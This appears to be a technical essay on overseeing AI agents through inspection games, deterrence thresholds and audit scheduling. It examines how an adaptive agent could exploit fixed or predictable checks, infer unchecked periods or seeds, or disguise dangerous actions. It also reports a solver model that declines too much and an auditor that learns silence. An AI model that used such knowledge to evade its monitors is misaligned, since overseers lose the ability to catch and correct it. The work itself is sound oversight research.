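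An experiment in Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* suggests that such a detector may be a long way off. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, because it had learned the wrong goal. They then let the agent hand over control to a mentor and compared ways of deciding when. The best methods were to ask when the agent had no strongly preferred action, or to ask at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Two sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random. Random asking works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm, so the agent can safely ask late, whereas an agent about to delete a backup has to ask before it acts.

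Even an agent that recognizes danger may not ask for help. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty, but replies that the approach is meant for training agents, not for catching misaligned ones after deployment. The agent is designed to be uncertain about its own objective, so that it has a reason to ask. Since people may respond slowly, it should do nothing or take a safe fallback action while it waits.

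An overseer who doesn't trust the agent to ask could run the unfamiliarity detector as a separate program and hold back any action it flags. The agent might still disguise a dangerous action as a familiar one, so the overseer should also check some of the remaining actions at random.

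## Agents that respond to being checked: inspection games and deterrence

Checks can deter bad actions as well as find them. An agent that knows someone might check its work may behave well even when nobody checks, and may stop behaving well once checks become too rare. Regret bounds don't account for this deterrence, because they take the agent's actions as given.

Suppose each check adds 1 to the overseer's loss and stops the action if it is bad, while each unchecked bad action adds 100. Suppose also that the agent behaves well as long as the overseer checks more than 5% of its actions at random, and otherwise misbehaves every time. (The 5% comes from the inspection game below.) An overseer who checks 6% sees only acceptable actions, and the checks add up to a loss of 60,000 over a million actions. For that sequence of actions, the best rule in hindsight was never to check, so the overseer's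 regret is 60,000. An algorithm that keeps regret to order √T has to check less and less when the actions always turn out fine, and once the rate falls to 5%, the agent starts to misbehave.

### Scoring an overseer when the agent reacts

Policy regret, as described earlier, lets the agent react to the alternative rule. It differs from ordinary regret only in the second term:

ordinary regret = Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min_y Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

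policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min_y Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

Here Xₜ is the overseer's decision in round t, y is the alternative, and fₜ is the loss in round t given all the decisions so far. If the alternatives are check rates, the overseer who checks 6% has a policy regret of about 10,000, because a rate just above 5% would have worked as well.

Ordinary regret compares the overseer's decisions with alternatives, but assumes that the agent would still react to the decisions the overseer actually made. Arora and colleagues point out that this could never happen, and that an algorithm can exploit it. If some decision provokes the agent into making every alternative equally bad, an algorithm that keeps choosing that decision has almost no regret, but only because it has made the alternatives look bad.

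As noted earlier, no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an agent with unlimited memory, but the overseer can limit it against a forgetful agent by holding each decision for a block of rounds. If the agent remembers only the last h decisions and each block lasts τ rounds, where τ is larger than h, policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + hT/τ + τ

where R(J) is the algorithm's ordinary regret bound over J rounds. The first term is the regret from learning once per block instead of once per round. The second covers the first h rounds of each block, when the agent is still reacting to the previous block, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. If R(J) is √J and the agent remembers 100 decisions, the best blocks in a million-action run are about 3,200 actions long, and the bound is about 91,000. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching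 Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, show that when the learner sees only the loss of its own decision, no algorithm can improve on order T^(2/3), even if the opponent's only reaction is to charge for switching decisions.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends policy regret to games in which the players' actions change the situation and each player sees only part of it. Its benchmark is the opponent's settled response once the learner has kept one policy for the length of the opponent's memory. An overseer who tries a new check rate should likewise wait before judging it, because the first results may still reflect the old rate.

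*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that if the opponent always chooses the response worst for the learner, minimizing policy regret amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

### The inspection game

Inspection games began with arms control in the 1960s. Melvin Dresher published an early version at the RAND Corporation in 1962, and Michael Maschler extended it in 1966. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

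In the simplest version, the overseer decides whether to check one action while the agent decides whether to misbehave. Neither knows the other's choice. Suppose the agent gains 1 from a bad action and loses 20 if the overseer catches it, and that it keeps the gain either way. The payoffs are:

| | Agent behaves | Agent misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks | overseer −1, agent 0 | overseer −1, agent −19 |
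| Overseer doesn't check | overseer 0, agent 0 | overseer −100, agent +1 |

This game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, because in every cell of the table either the overseer or the agent would do better by choosing differently. If the overseer always checks, the agent behaves and the checks are wasted. If the overseer then stops checking, the agent misbehaves, which gives the overseer a reason to check again.

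An equilibrium exists only if both choose at random. If the overseer checks with probability q, misbehaving gives the agent an average of 1 − 20q, and behaving gives it 0. In general, for a gain g and a loss L, the agent does better by behaving if

**q > g/L.**

If the agent keeps its gain when caught, a gain of 1 and a loss of 20 give a threshold of 5%. Raising the loss to 100 lowers the threshold to 1%, but with a loss of 0.5, even checking every action wouldn't deter the agent. The threshold also rises with the gain. With a loss of 20, checking 6% of actions deters the agent from those that gain it 1, but not from those that gain it 2, for which the threshold is 10%. If the agent also forfeits the gain when caught, the threshold is g/(g + L), or about 4.8% for a gain of 1 and a loss of 20.

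At equilibrium, the overseer checks 5% of actions, which makes the agent indifferent between behaving and misbehaving. The agent misbehaves 1% of the time, so the overseer loses the same amount on average whether it checks an action (1) or skips the check (1% of 100). Over a million actions, the agent takes 10,000 bad actions and the overseer misses 9,500 of them. The overseer's total loss is 1,000,000, the same as if it had checked everything.

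### What commitment changes

Maschler noticed that an inspector can do much better by committing to a check rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who does this with a "roulette wheel" or another random device whose probability the inspected party can verify. If the overseer in the example commits to 6%, the agent behaves every time and the total cost is 60,000 instead of 1,000,000. This rate is hardly higher than the equilibrium rate without commitment. The total cost falls because the agent knows the overseer won't lower the rate when all the checks come back clean.

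A promise to keep checking at a set rate is hard to honor, because each check that finds nothing wrong is a reason to check less often. A program that checks at a fixed rate may be more credible than a review team that has to justify its budget, as long as nobody quietly changes the rate.

Commitment matters even more when checks only inform, meaning that the audit happens after the damage. The overseer then loses 101 if it catches a bad action and 100 if it doesn't, so in a single round without commitment it has no reason to audit, and the agent always misbehaves. With commitment, the agent never takes the bad action, so the outcome is the same as with checks that intercept.

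Larger penalties also have different effects with and without commitment. Suppose the penalty rises from 20 to 100. Without commitment, the equilibrium check rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the agent still misbehaves 1% of the time because that rate depends only on the overseer's payoffs. With fewer checks, the overseer misses 9,900 bad actions instead of 9,500. The political scientist George Tsebelis concluded in a 1990 paper, *Penalty has no impact on crime*, that larger penalties likewise fail to reduce crime. With commitment, the overseer deters the agent at either penalty but needs only a fifth as many checks at the larger one.

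An overseer who learns a check rate by trial and error can end up with a high loss. If the overseer and the agent both use algorithms that keep ordinary regret low, their average play approaches the equilibrium without commitment, where the overseer loses 1 per action. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves that ordinary and policy regret can conflict in general, but that both can be low if the opponent is self-interested and uses a similar learning algorithm. However, this guarantee compares the overseer only with fixed decisions. Always checking would also lose 1 per action, so the overseer has no policy regret, even though committing to a 6% check rate would lose only 0.06. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) removes this restriction with "repeated policy regret", which compares the player with other strategies and lets the opponents respond to the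 history each strategy would have produced.

A fixed number of checks deters less well than a fixed rate if the agent can count them. In Dresher's game, the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. Take one check for ten actions, and an agent that loses 20 and forfeits its gain if caught. By von Stengel's formula, the overseer should use the check with probability 1/(n + 20) when n actions remain, so 1/30 at first. If the overseer commits to this, the agent behaves until it sees the check and then misbehaves freely. The overseer uses up the check before the last action 30% of the time. An independent 5% chance on every action would deter the agent throughout, with only half a check on average. (The next section covers the timing of checks in detail.)

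Von Stengel also shows that the overseer doesn't need to know how many bad actions it has missed. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the best inspection probability depends only on how many periods and inspections are left. This matters because an overseer rarely finds out what happened between checks.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this reasoning to two language models in training at Princeton. One model, the solver, answers a question. The other, the auditor, decides whether to have the answer examined. The solver gets an extra benefit Ω from misbehaving, for example by giving a persuasive wrong answer, and the auditor's own reward determines how often it audits. If Ω is positive but smaller than the penalty gap, and auditing pays only when it finds errors,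 the one equilibrium is

probability that the solver behaves = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

probability of an audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

where r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, r_audit is the cost of an audit, and r_fp is the penalty for a false alarm. The gap r_A − r_M is what the solver loses when an audit catches it.

The second line is the deterrence threshold again, which is 5% with Ω = 1 and a gap of 20. Raising the solver's penalty only reduces auditing, so to make the solver behave more often, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. If the auditor gets a reward of 1 for a catch and loses 0.1 for each audit and 0.1 for each false alarm, the solver behaves 82% of the time. If the reward for a catch is 10, the solver behaves 98% of the time.

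Real training may never reach this equilibrium, because learners that adjust gradually don't necessarily settle there. The designer's best outcome, a well-behaved solver and no audits, isn't an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a controller that changes the rewards during training to keep the two models near a good outcome.

The experiment used programming problems and two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, one as solver and one as auditor. The solver either writes code or declines. The auditor either writes one test meant to expose a bug or stays silent. The controller chooses among eight sets of rewards by Thompson sampling, trains each model in turn, and scores the combined outcomes: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed error.

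The main measure was the hallucination rate, the share of all outputs that were wrong solutions. These are the results after 80 rounds on held-out problems:

| Training method | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Before training with the controller | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, simple right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, rewards chosen by the controller | 28.6% |

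The controller's result is 52% below the best baseline. Agarwal and colleagues trained each method for the same number of steps but ran each only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

A penalty for bad work can make an agent avoid work, and much of the improvement here came from the solver declining more often. It mostly declined problems it couldn't solve. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had declined, 86% of its answers were wrong, compared with 58% across all problems. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, its hallucination rate was 56.75%, 32% lower than the 84% with right-or-wrong rewards. But it declined so often there that it solved fewer problems overall, and by the designer's own values it did worse than the untrained model.

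With fixed default rewards, the auditor had almost stopped auditing by round 46, staying silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as an example of the paradox, in which a better solver removes the auditor's incentive to check. That explains only part of the result, because about 60% of the solver's outputs on held-out problems were still wrong at the end. The default rewards also didn't penalize silence about a bad answer, but they deducted 2 points for an invalid test. An auditor that often wrote invalid tests could therefore learn to stay silent however many errors the solver made.

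The controller also did better when it changed the rewards less often. With the same total training, 40 longer rounds worked better than 80, and 160 worked worst. Each setting was again run only once, but the result fits the reason for using blocks against an agent with memory, since the controller can't judge a set of rewards until both models have adapted to it.

To stop an auditor from hiding errors by staying silent, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge, such as a person, examine every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither model would know which answers the judge will see. The solver's incentive then depends on how likely the judge is to see a bad answer, which can be much higher than the overall check rate. Suppose the auditor flags 10% of bad answers and 1% of good ones, and the judge examines 0.5% of the others. If nearly all answers are good, the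 judge sees about 1.5% of all answers but 10.5% of bad ones, which is above the 5% threshold if the judge is always right. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested this proposal.

### Audits for the worst equilibrium

At an audit rate of exactly 5%, the agent in the inspection game is indifferent between behaving and misbehaving. Von Stengel assumes that it behaves, because the overseer could otherwise raise the rate slightly. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, make the opposite assumption. In their model, an overseer commits to audit rates for different kinds of claims, and a large population of agents then settles on whichever equilibrium is worst for the overseer. Their examples are welfare and loan applications, but an AI agent that reports how thoroughly it tested its code could also gain by exaggerating.

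In one of their examples, an honest low claim pays 1 and a high claim pays 2. Half the applicants are entitled only to the low payment. A false high claim gains them 1 and costs them 4 if an audit catches it, so the threshold is again gain divided by loss, or 25%. Each audit costs the overseer 1. At exactly 25%, everyone entitled to the low payment may lie, and the overseer's average payoff is 0.25 per applicant. Just above 25%, nobody lies and the payoff is nearly 1.875. No rate is exactly optimal, because the overseer can always move closer to the threshold, but a rate slightly above it loses almost nothing. An overseer who isn't sure where the threshold lies should therefore risk auditing too often rather than too rarely.

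Das and colleagues give an algorithm for cases where the overseer doesn't know how many applicants are entitled to each payment and the mix may change from round to round. Its regret over T rounds is of order n√(Tm² log m), where n is the size of the population and m is the number of claim types. With three types and a million rounds, that is about 3,100 per applicant, ignoring constants. This regret compares the overseer with the best fixed audit rates, taking into account how agents would respond to those rates. The impossibility result for policy regret doesn't apply because these agents respond only to the current rates. The algorithm requires knowing every payment and penalty, and the equivalents for an AI agent are much harder to measure.

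Das and colleagues prove that larger penalties never hurt an overseer who can commit, because the overseer can lower the audit rate in proportion and leave every agent's incentives unchanged. They also show that if penalties don't rise faster than payments in percentage terms, the overseer gains nothing by seeing all the claims before setting the audit rates.

If the audit budget is too small, it can fail to deter any lying. In the example, if the overseer can audit at most a quarter of all applicants, it is an equilibrium for everyone to claim the high payment under any audit policy. When more applicants lie, the same number of audits is spread over more high claims, so each liar is less likely to be caught.

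### When the agent wants oversight to work

Both models assume that the agent and the overseer want different things. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that has a reason to cooperate. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees it. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees in the same step.

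The main theorem covers potential games, in which one shared function tracks how much each player gains from changing its own strategy. It also assumes that the human doesn't benefit merely from the agent asking more often. If the agent then gains by acting on its own instead of asking, the human is no worse off. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. If their rewards differ from a shared one by at most κ per step, the human's loss is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 4, compared with a penalty of 50 for one unsafe action in the paper's first experiment.

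For a more realistic test, Overman and Bayati used 144 simulated tasks with risky steps, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without a clear guest list. They trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model with the same reward, one as the agent and one as the human. On tasks not used in training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. Real people would probably be less consistent, especially after hundreds of requests.

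The result shows that two learners can coordinate on where checks are useful, but this depends mostly on their shared reward. An agent that gains from a bad action can choose not to ask, and the human then can't stop it. Overman and Bayati intend the game for agents that aren't trying to evade control, and they say it complements outside monitoring.

### What counts as a penalty for a model

Calculating the deterrence threshold requires a gain and a loss, but it isn't obvious what either is for an AI model. A fine wouldn't deter a model that doesn't want money. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the question by saying that training "incentivizes" a behavior if it makes that behavior more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Under this definition, the threshold depends on average reward. If an unchecked bad action earns a training reward of 1 and a checked one earns −19, a check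 rate of 6% gives bad actions an average reward of −0.2. Good actions earn 0, so training should on average make bad actions rarer, even if the model doesn't know that checks exist.

But the average effect of checking can take many actions to appear. At a check rate of 6%, training rewards 94% of bad actions, and a run of 20 bad actions has a 29% chance of containing no check. At a rate of 20%, that chance is about 1%. A model could learn the bad habit during an unchecked run, before any penalty. A developer who relies on training should therefore check at a rate well above the threshold, particularly if bad actions are rare.

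Once training ends and its weights are fixed, a model that doesn't reason about checks will behave the same whether the overseer checks 6% of its actions or none, until its tasks change or someone retrains it. More checks would find more of its errors but wouldn't deter any. A model that does reason about checks could respond immediately to a new check rate, and to a threat it never encountered in training.

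Withdrawing a model from use is a penalty only if the model has something to lose. Suppose it values each remaining action in deployment at 0.01 and gains 1 from a bad action. At a check rate of 5%, the threat deters it only while more than 2,000 actions remain, because only then does the expected loss exceed the gain. If it values deployment solely as an opportunity to misbehave, the threat doesn't deter it at all. On average, it is first caught on its 20th bad action, and withdrawal only prevents further ones. The company that makes the model loses money when customers stop using it, so the inspection game may describe the company's incentives better than the model's.

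An overseer could test whether the threat of checks affects an agent's behavior by telling the agent, in some randomly chosen runs, that the check rate is high and, in the others, that it is low. The overseer would then audit equally large random samples from both groups. If the agent misbehaves equally often in both, the announced rate probably isn't deterring it, and the overseer should plan on having to catch its errors.

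## Fixed and random audit schedules: which can be exploited

An overseer who checks 10% of an agent's actions still has to choose which 10%. An adaptive agent responds to the hazard rate, the probability that the overseer will check the next action given everything the agent knows. Schedules with the same check rate can have very different hazard rates. The examples below reuse the inspection game's agent, which gains 1 from a bad action and loses 20 if the overseer catches it, so it misbehaves whenever the hazard rate is below 5%.

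### Three ways to check one action in ten

Suppose the overseer checks every tenth action. An agent that has noticed the pattern can misbehave on the other nine without risk, which amounts to 900,000 times in a million actions.

The overseer could instead divide the run into blocks of ten and check one randomly chosen action in each. The hazard rate is 1/10 on the first action. If that action isn't checked, the check must fall on one of the other nine, so the rate rises to 1/9, then 1/8, and finally to 100% if only the last action remains. But once the agent has seen the check, it knows that the rest of the block is safe. A check on action k leaves 10 − k safe actions, an average of 4.5 per block, or 450,000 per million actions. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that US nursing homes similarly slacken in the low-risk period after an inspection.

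If the overseer decides at random, independently for each action, whether to check it, every action has a 10% chance of being checked, whatever has happened before, so the agent never knows that an action will go unchecked. The overseer could lower the check rate to 6% and still deter every bad action, which the other two schedules fail to do even at 10%.

| Schedule | Hazard rate | Known safe actions in a million | Longest run without a check | Checks per 100 actions |
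|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenth action | 0% nine times, then 100% | 900,000 | 9 actions | 10 |
| One random check per block of ten | 10% rising to 100%, then 0% after the check | 450,000 | 18 actions | 10 |
| Coin toss for each action | always 10% | none | no limit, typically about 115 in a million | usually 4 to 16 |

A random schedule that the agent can look up is no better than a fixed one. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure to a regulator 12 times and can exaggerate it by five percentage points. The regulator audits four reports picked at random. When the company knew which four, it was honest in those and exaggerated in the other eight, and was never caught. When the regulator kept the draw secret, it caught the company in all 30 runs, even if the company guessed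 which four reports to keep honest, because such a guess has only a 1 in 495 chance of being right. Burnat and Davidson programmed the company's behavior, so the simulation shows what each schedule makes possible, not what real companies would do.

The gap in the block schedule exists only if the agent notices the check. If the overseer picks an action from the logs after the block has ended, the agent can't react to the check within the block, and the hazard rate is 10% throughout. But such checks can't stop a bad action.

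Larger blocks also help. If a block of N actions contains n checks, an average of (N − n)/(n + 1) actions come after the last check. With 100 checks in every 1,000 actions, that is about nine actions, or 0.9%. The agent can exploit about 2% of its actions if we also count those where the hazard rate is above zero but below 5%.

### What regularity offers in return

Blocks make the workload steadier. If the agent takes 100 actions an hour, reviewers always have ten to look at, while coin tosses could give them four in one hour and 16 in the next.

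Blocks are also better at finding bursts of errors. Twenty consecutive actions contain at least one whole block of ten wherever they start, so the overseer always checks at least one of them. Coin tosses miss such a burst 12% of the time. Blocks also measure the length of long bursts more precisely. If 1,000 actions in a row are bad, an overseer using blocks checks 100 of them, give or take one. With coin tosses, the number typically varies by about ten, so the estimated length is off by about 100 actions. This advantage disappears when errors are scattered at random.

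Checking every tenth action keeps the workload steady, but it can mislead the overseer even if the agent is oblivious. If a coding agent happens to run its tests after every nine edits, the overseer might check all of its test runs and none of its edits.

The overseer can combine the methods by checking one random action in each block of 25 and also giving every action an independent 6% chance of a check. This checks about 9.8% of actions. The overseer never skips more than 48 actions in a row, and the hazard rate never falls below 6%, even after the agent has seen the block's check.

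### A minimum probability for every action

Most overseers would rather spend their checks on risky actions. Suppose a million actions include 10,000 that are irreversible, 90,000 that are moderately risky and 900,000 that are routine. With 100,000 checks, the overseer could check everything in the first two groups and nothing in the third. But the agent could then predict that 900,000 actions would go unchecked, as many as if the overseer checked every tenth one. With the same number of checks, the overseer could instead cover all of the irreversible actions, a random 30% of the moderately risky ones and a random 7% of the routine ones, so the agent couldn't be sure that any action would go unchecked.

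The deterrence threshold determines how high the minimum must be. The agent can choose whichever type of bad action pays best, so the overseer has to check each type i at a rate qᵢ above its own threshold:

qᵢ > gᵢ/L for every type i.

Here gᵢ is the agent's gain from a bad action of type i, and L is its loss if caught. For routine actions, gᵢ is the largest gain from any bad action that the overseer's risk score would classify as routine. If L is 20, the 7% rate above deters the agent only if that gain is below 1.4.

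Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive the same kind of floor on the audit rate for a lender whose applicants can lie. In their example, an applicant who falls just short of acceptance could earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, overstate income at a cost of 0.3, or overstate assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught rather than accepted makes the applicant worse off by 2. Compared with earning the credential, lying saves 0.3 for income and 0.4 for assets. Dividing these savings by 2 gives floors of 15% and 20%. If the lender audits 25% of asset claims but only 5% of income claims, the applicant overstates income instead.

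An overseer can therefore lower the floor by making honest work easier. If the credential cost only 0.4, the floors would fall to 5% and 10%. Giving a coding agent a quick way to run its tests could have the same effect, because the agent would gain less by falsely claiming to have run them.

An overseer who doesn't know these gains can learn them through audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the resulting regret grows as √T if the gains vary smoothly from one agent to the next, but as T^(2/3) if many agents have exactly the same gain, as copies of one model might.

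Deterring an agent can require a much higher checking rate than learning does. Selective sampling checks only about one action in 500 when all the rules agree, which wouldn't deter an agent with a 5% threshold. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends adding random audits to those triggered by suspicious behavior, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

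If the overseer can't check all actions often enough to deter bad ones, it shouldn't spread its checks evenly. Randomly checking 2% of all actions deters nothing when the threshold is 5%. With the same number of checks, the overseer could randomly check 6% of the most dangerous third of actions, tell the agent so, and deter the bad ones among them. This resembles a 2006 result by the economist Edward Lazear, who concluded, according to *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020), that monitoring should be predictable if it is very costly and random otherwise.

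### Fewer checks after good behavior

Checking less after a run of good results saves effort but lets the agent infer when the hazard rate is low. Methods like DE-CuSum are the most extreme case, since they stop checking altogether for a known number of actions.

Random checks have the same weakness if their rate falls too far. Suppose the overseer checks 10% of actions until 50 checks in a row are clean, then 2% until a check finds a bad action. An agent that knows this behaves well for about 500 actions and then misbehaves until the overseer catches it, which takes 50 actions on average. It gains 50 from the bad actions, loses 20 when caught, and starts again. About 9% of its actions are bad, although the overseer checks 9.3% of all its actions. Checking every action with the same 9.3% probability would have deterred all the bad ones.

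Burnat and Davidson tested a similar rule. The regulator audited two of the 12 reports and, if it found a suspicious gap, every report after that. This worked well against a company that always exaggerated, because the regulator caught it at the first audit and then checked every later report. A company that knew the two audit dates was honest on both, so it never triggered the extra audits. It exaggerated in the other ten reports, two more than under a known schedule of four audits.

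An overseer can still reward good behavior with fewer checks, as long as the rate stays above the floor. In the example, the rate could fall from 10% to 6%.

### Inspecting to learn and inspecting to motivate

Random audit schedules aren't always best. Varas and colleagues study a regulator and a firm whose quality is either high or low. The firm's quality resets at random times, λ times a year on average, and is more likely to reset to high when the firm makes more effort. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high, and an inspection reveals its true quality. The regulator commits to an inspection schedule in advance and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

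Effort today pays off only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection. If that inspection is a time τ away, the firm discounts it by e^(−(r+λ)τ), where r is its ordinary discount rate. Varas and colleagues prove that the firm makes a full effort exactly when, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r+λ)τ)] ≥ z, where z = k(r + λ)/λ

and k is the cost of effort. This leads to two simple schedules:

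- With inspections at fixed intervals, the firm's motivation is weakest right after an inspection. The longest interval that still works is ln(1/z)/(r + λ).
- With a constant hazard rate h, the left side is always h/(h + r + λ). The lowest rate that works is (r + λ)z/(1 − z).

If r = 0.1, λ = 0.9 and k = 0.45, then z is 0.5. The regulator then needs 1.44 inspections a year on a fixed schedule (one every 0.69 years), but an average of only one a year, or 31% fewer, if inspections are random with a constant hazard rate. The fixed schedule needs more because it gives the firm barely enough motivation just after each inspection and more than enough just before the next, while the constant rate always gives it just enough. Varas and colleagues prove that no schedule costs less than the constant rate if the regulator inspects only to motivate the firm.

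If the regulator only wants to know the firm's quality, periodic inspections are best. Inspecting again right after the last inspection would reveal nothing new. Uncertainty grows with time, so the regulator should wait until the information is worth an inspection and then inspect with probability one. Random inspections would often come too early or too late. An overseer watching an oblivious agent for drift is in much the same position.

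When both aims matter, the best schedule can combine fixed and random timing. After each inspection, the regulator leaves the firm alone for a quiet period, inspects with a fixed probability when that period ends, and from then on inspects at random at a constant rate. In the example, if the quiet period is 0.4 years, the regulator must inspect with a probability of 49% when it ends, and at a rate of one a year after that. Without the 49% chance, the firm would have too little reason to work during the quiet period. A regulator of many firms can keep two lists, one of recently inspected firms that it leaves alone and one from which it picks firms at random.

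Lower inspection costs favor periodic reviews, because the regulator then inspects often just to stay informed, and these inspections already motivate the firm. A higher cost of effort favors random inspections, as does quality that changes very fast if inspections are correspondingly cheap. The case of fast-changing quality and cheap inspections is probably the closest to an AI agent that can behave well in one action and badly in the next.

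### Breakthroughs, breakdowns and risky dates

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) gives a different rule for choosing between fixed and random schedules, because inspections in its model show what the agent did in the past, not just its current quality. An agent secretly works or shirks on a project. Work produces breakthroughs at a rate λ_G, shirking produces breakdowns at a rate λ_B, and either one ends the project. If an inspection reveals earlier shirking, the overseer cancels the project. If inspections are perfect and λ_G is larger, as for an entrepreneur seeking a discovery, the cheapest way to keep the agent working is to inspect at regular intervals. If λ_B is larger, as for a worker guarding a nuclear plant, the cheapest way is to inspect at random times with a constant hazard rate.

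Each side's attitude to risk over timing explains this. Suppose an inspection comes either in exactly one year or, depending on a coin toss, now or in two years. At a discount rate of 1 a year, the fixed inspection has a present value of e^(−1), or 0.37, and the random one has a present value of (1 + e^(−2))/2, or 0.57, about 1.5 times as much. At a discount rate of 2, the values are 0.14 and 0.51, a ratio of 3.8. Random timing therefore increases the present value of an inspection, and the increase is proportionally larger at higher discount rates.

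The overseer expects the agent to work, so it discounts the cost of a future inspection at a rate of λ_G + r, because the inspection will happen only if no breakthrough comes first. A shirking agent discounts the threat of that inspection at λ_B + r, because it will face the inspection only if no breakdown comes first. The overseer should randomize inspections when λ_B is larger than λ_G, since randomness then adds more to the threat than to the cost. When λ_G is larger, randomness adds more to the cost.

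If the overseer took this argument to its extreme and inspected either immediately or very late, an agent that got past the early date would know it was safe for a long time and start to shirk. A constant hazard rate avoids this because the chance of an inspection in the next moment, given that none has happened yet, stays the same.

Here are the total discounted numbers of inspections in two of Ball and Knoepfle's examples. The project is worth 1.25 to an agent that always works and, if there are no inspections, 2 to one that always shirks.

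| Work mainly | λ_G + r | λ_B + r | Fixed intervals | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prevents breakdowns | 1 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.20 |
| produces breakthroughs | 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

If the two rates are equal, both schedules cost the same. Ball and Knoepfle conclude that randomness had an advantage in earlier models because of the kind of inspection in those models. If each check reveals everything since the last one, the agent can't safely misbehave early in the interval, because the next check will find the evidence. An overseer with complete logs and enough time to read them could therefore rely on regular audits. Under the three schedules at the start of this section, however, the overseer never looks at the actions it skips.

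If inspections are imperfect because shirking leaves evidence only some of the time, a second inspection soon after the first will probably find the same thing, so the overseer should space them out. Regular intervals can then be best even when λ_B is somewhat larger than λ_G. When λ_B is much larger, the best schedule again has a quiet period, then a fixed probability of an inspection, then a constant hazard rate. But if the evidence disappears soon after the agent goes back to work, random inspections are best, because the agent could otherwise shirk and go back to work just before each inspection.

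### Keeping checks unpredictable

A computer generates its coin tosses from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the tosses. An agent that knew the seed could identify the 900,000 unchecked actions in advance. The overseer should therefore use a cryptographic random number generator, store the seed where the agent can't read it, and replace it regularly.

Random inspections make it harder for an overseer to prove that it is inspecting as promised. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational Enforcement*, show that an inspector who can't commit to a schedule gains nothing from randomness, because nobody can tell a skipped inspection from one that was never due. When inspections are periodic, the agent notices a missed one and stops complying, which gives the inspector a reason to turn up. Varas and colleagues attribute the regular safety checks of US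 aircraft to the value of the information, but Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that the need to appear vigilant may also be a reason. Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, find that an inspector without commitment does inspect at random when trust is high, but the agent then makes only a partial effort.

As remedies, Wagner and Knoepfle propose having one institution plan the inspections and another carry them out, and keeping public records that anyone can verify. Idowu and colleagues similarly want the team that trains AI agents for performance to have no control over the thresholds for detecting misconduct. With software, the overseer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed for its coin tosses in advance, and the seed itself after the period ends. Anyone with the logs can then confirm that the overseer made every check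 the tosses required.

The overseer must also avoid running out of checks. If it has exactly 100,000 checks for a million actions and checks each action with 10% probability, it has about an even chance of using them up early. On average, the last 1,200 actions then have no chance of being checked. Lowering the rate to 9.9% reduces the chance of running out to about 1 in 2,500. With only ten checks for 100 actions, the rate would have to fall to about 5% to reduce that chance to 1%, so blocks make more sense for small budgets.

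A long gap between checks can make an agent think the overseer has run out of them, even when it hasn't. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, Lukyanov (2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to audit often. Each period without an audit makes the firm think a low-capacity inspector is more likely. Under certain conditions, a long enough silence leads the firm to break the rules even if the inspector has high capacity and is trying as hard as it can. Suppose an agent misbehaves once it expects a check rate below 5%, and initially believes there is an 80% chance that the rate is 10% and a 20% chance that it is 1%. It starts to misbehave after 17 unchecked actions in a row. If the overseer decides whether to check each action by a 10% coin toss, one gap in six is at least that long, compared with 3% of gaps if it checks one random action in each block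 of ten. This is another reason to combine blocks with coin tosses. Lukyanov also finds that, for the same initial average audit rate, a higher guaranteed minimum keeps the firm's expected rate higher during a silence than a higher maximum does.

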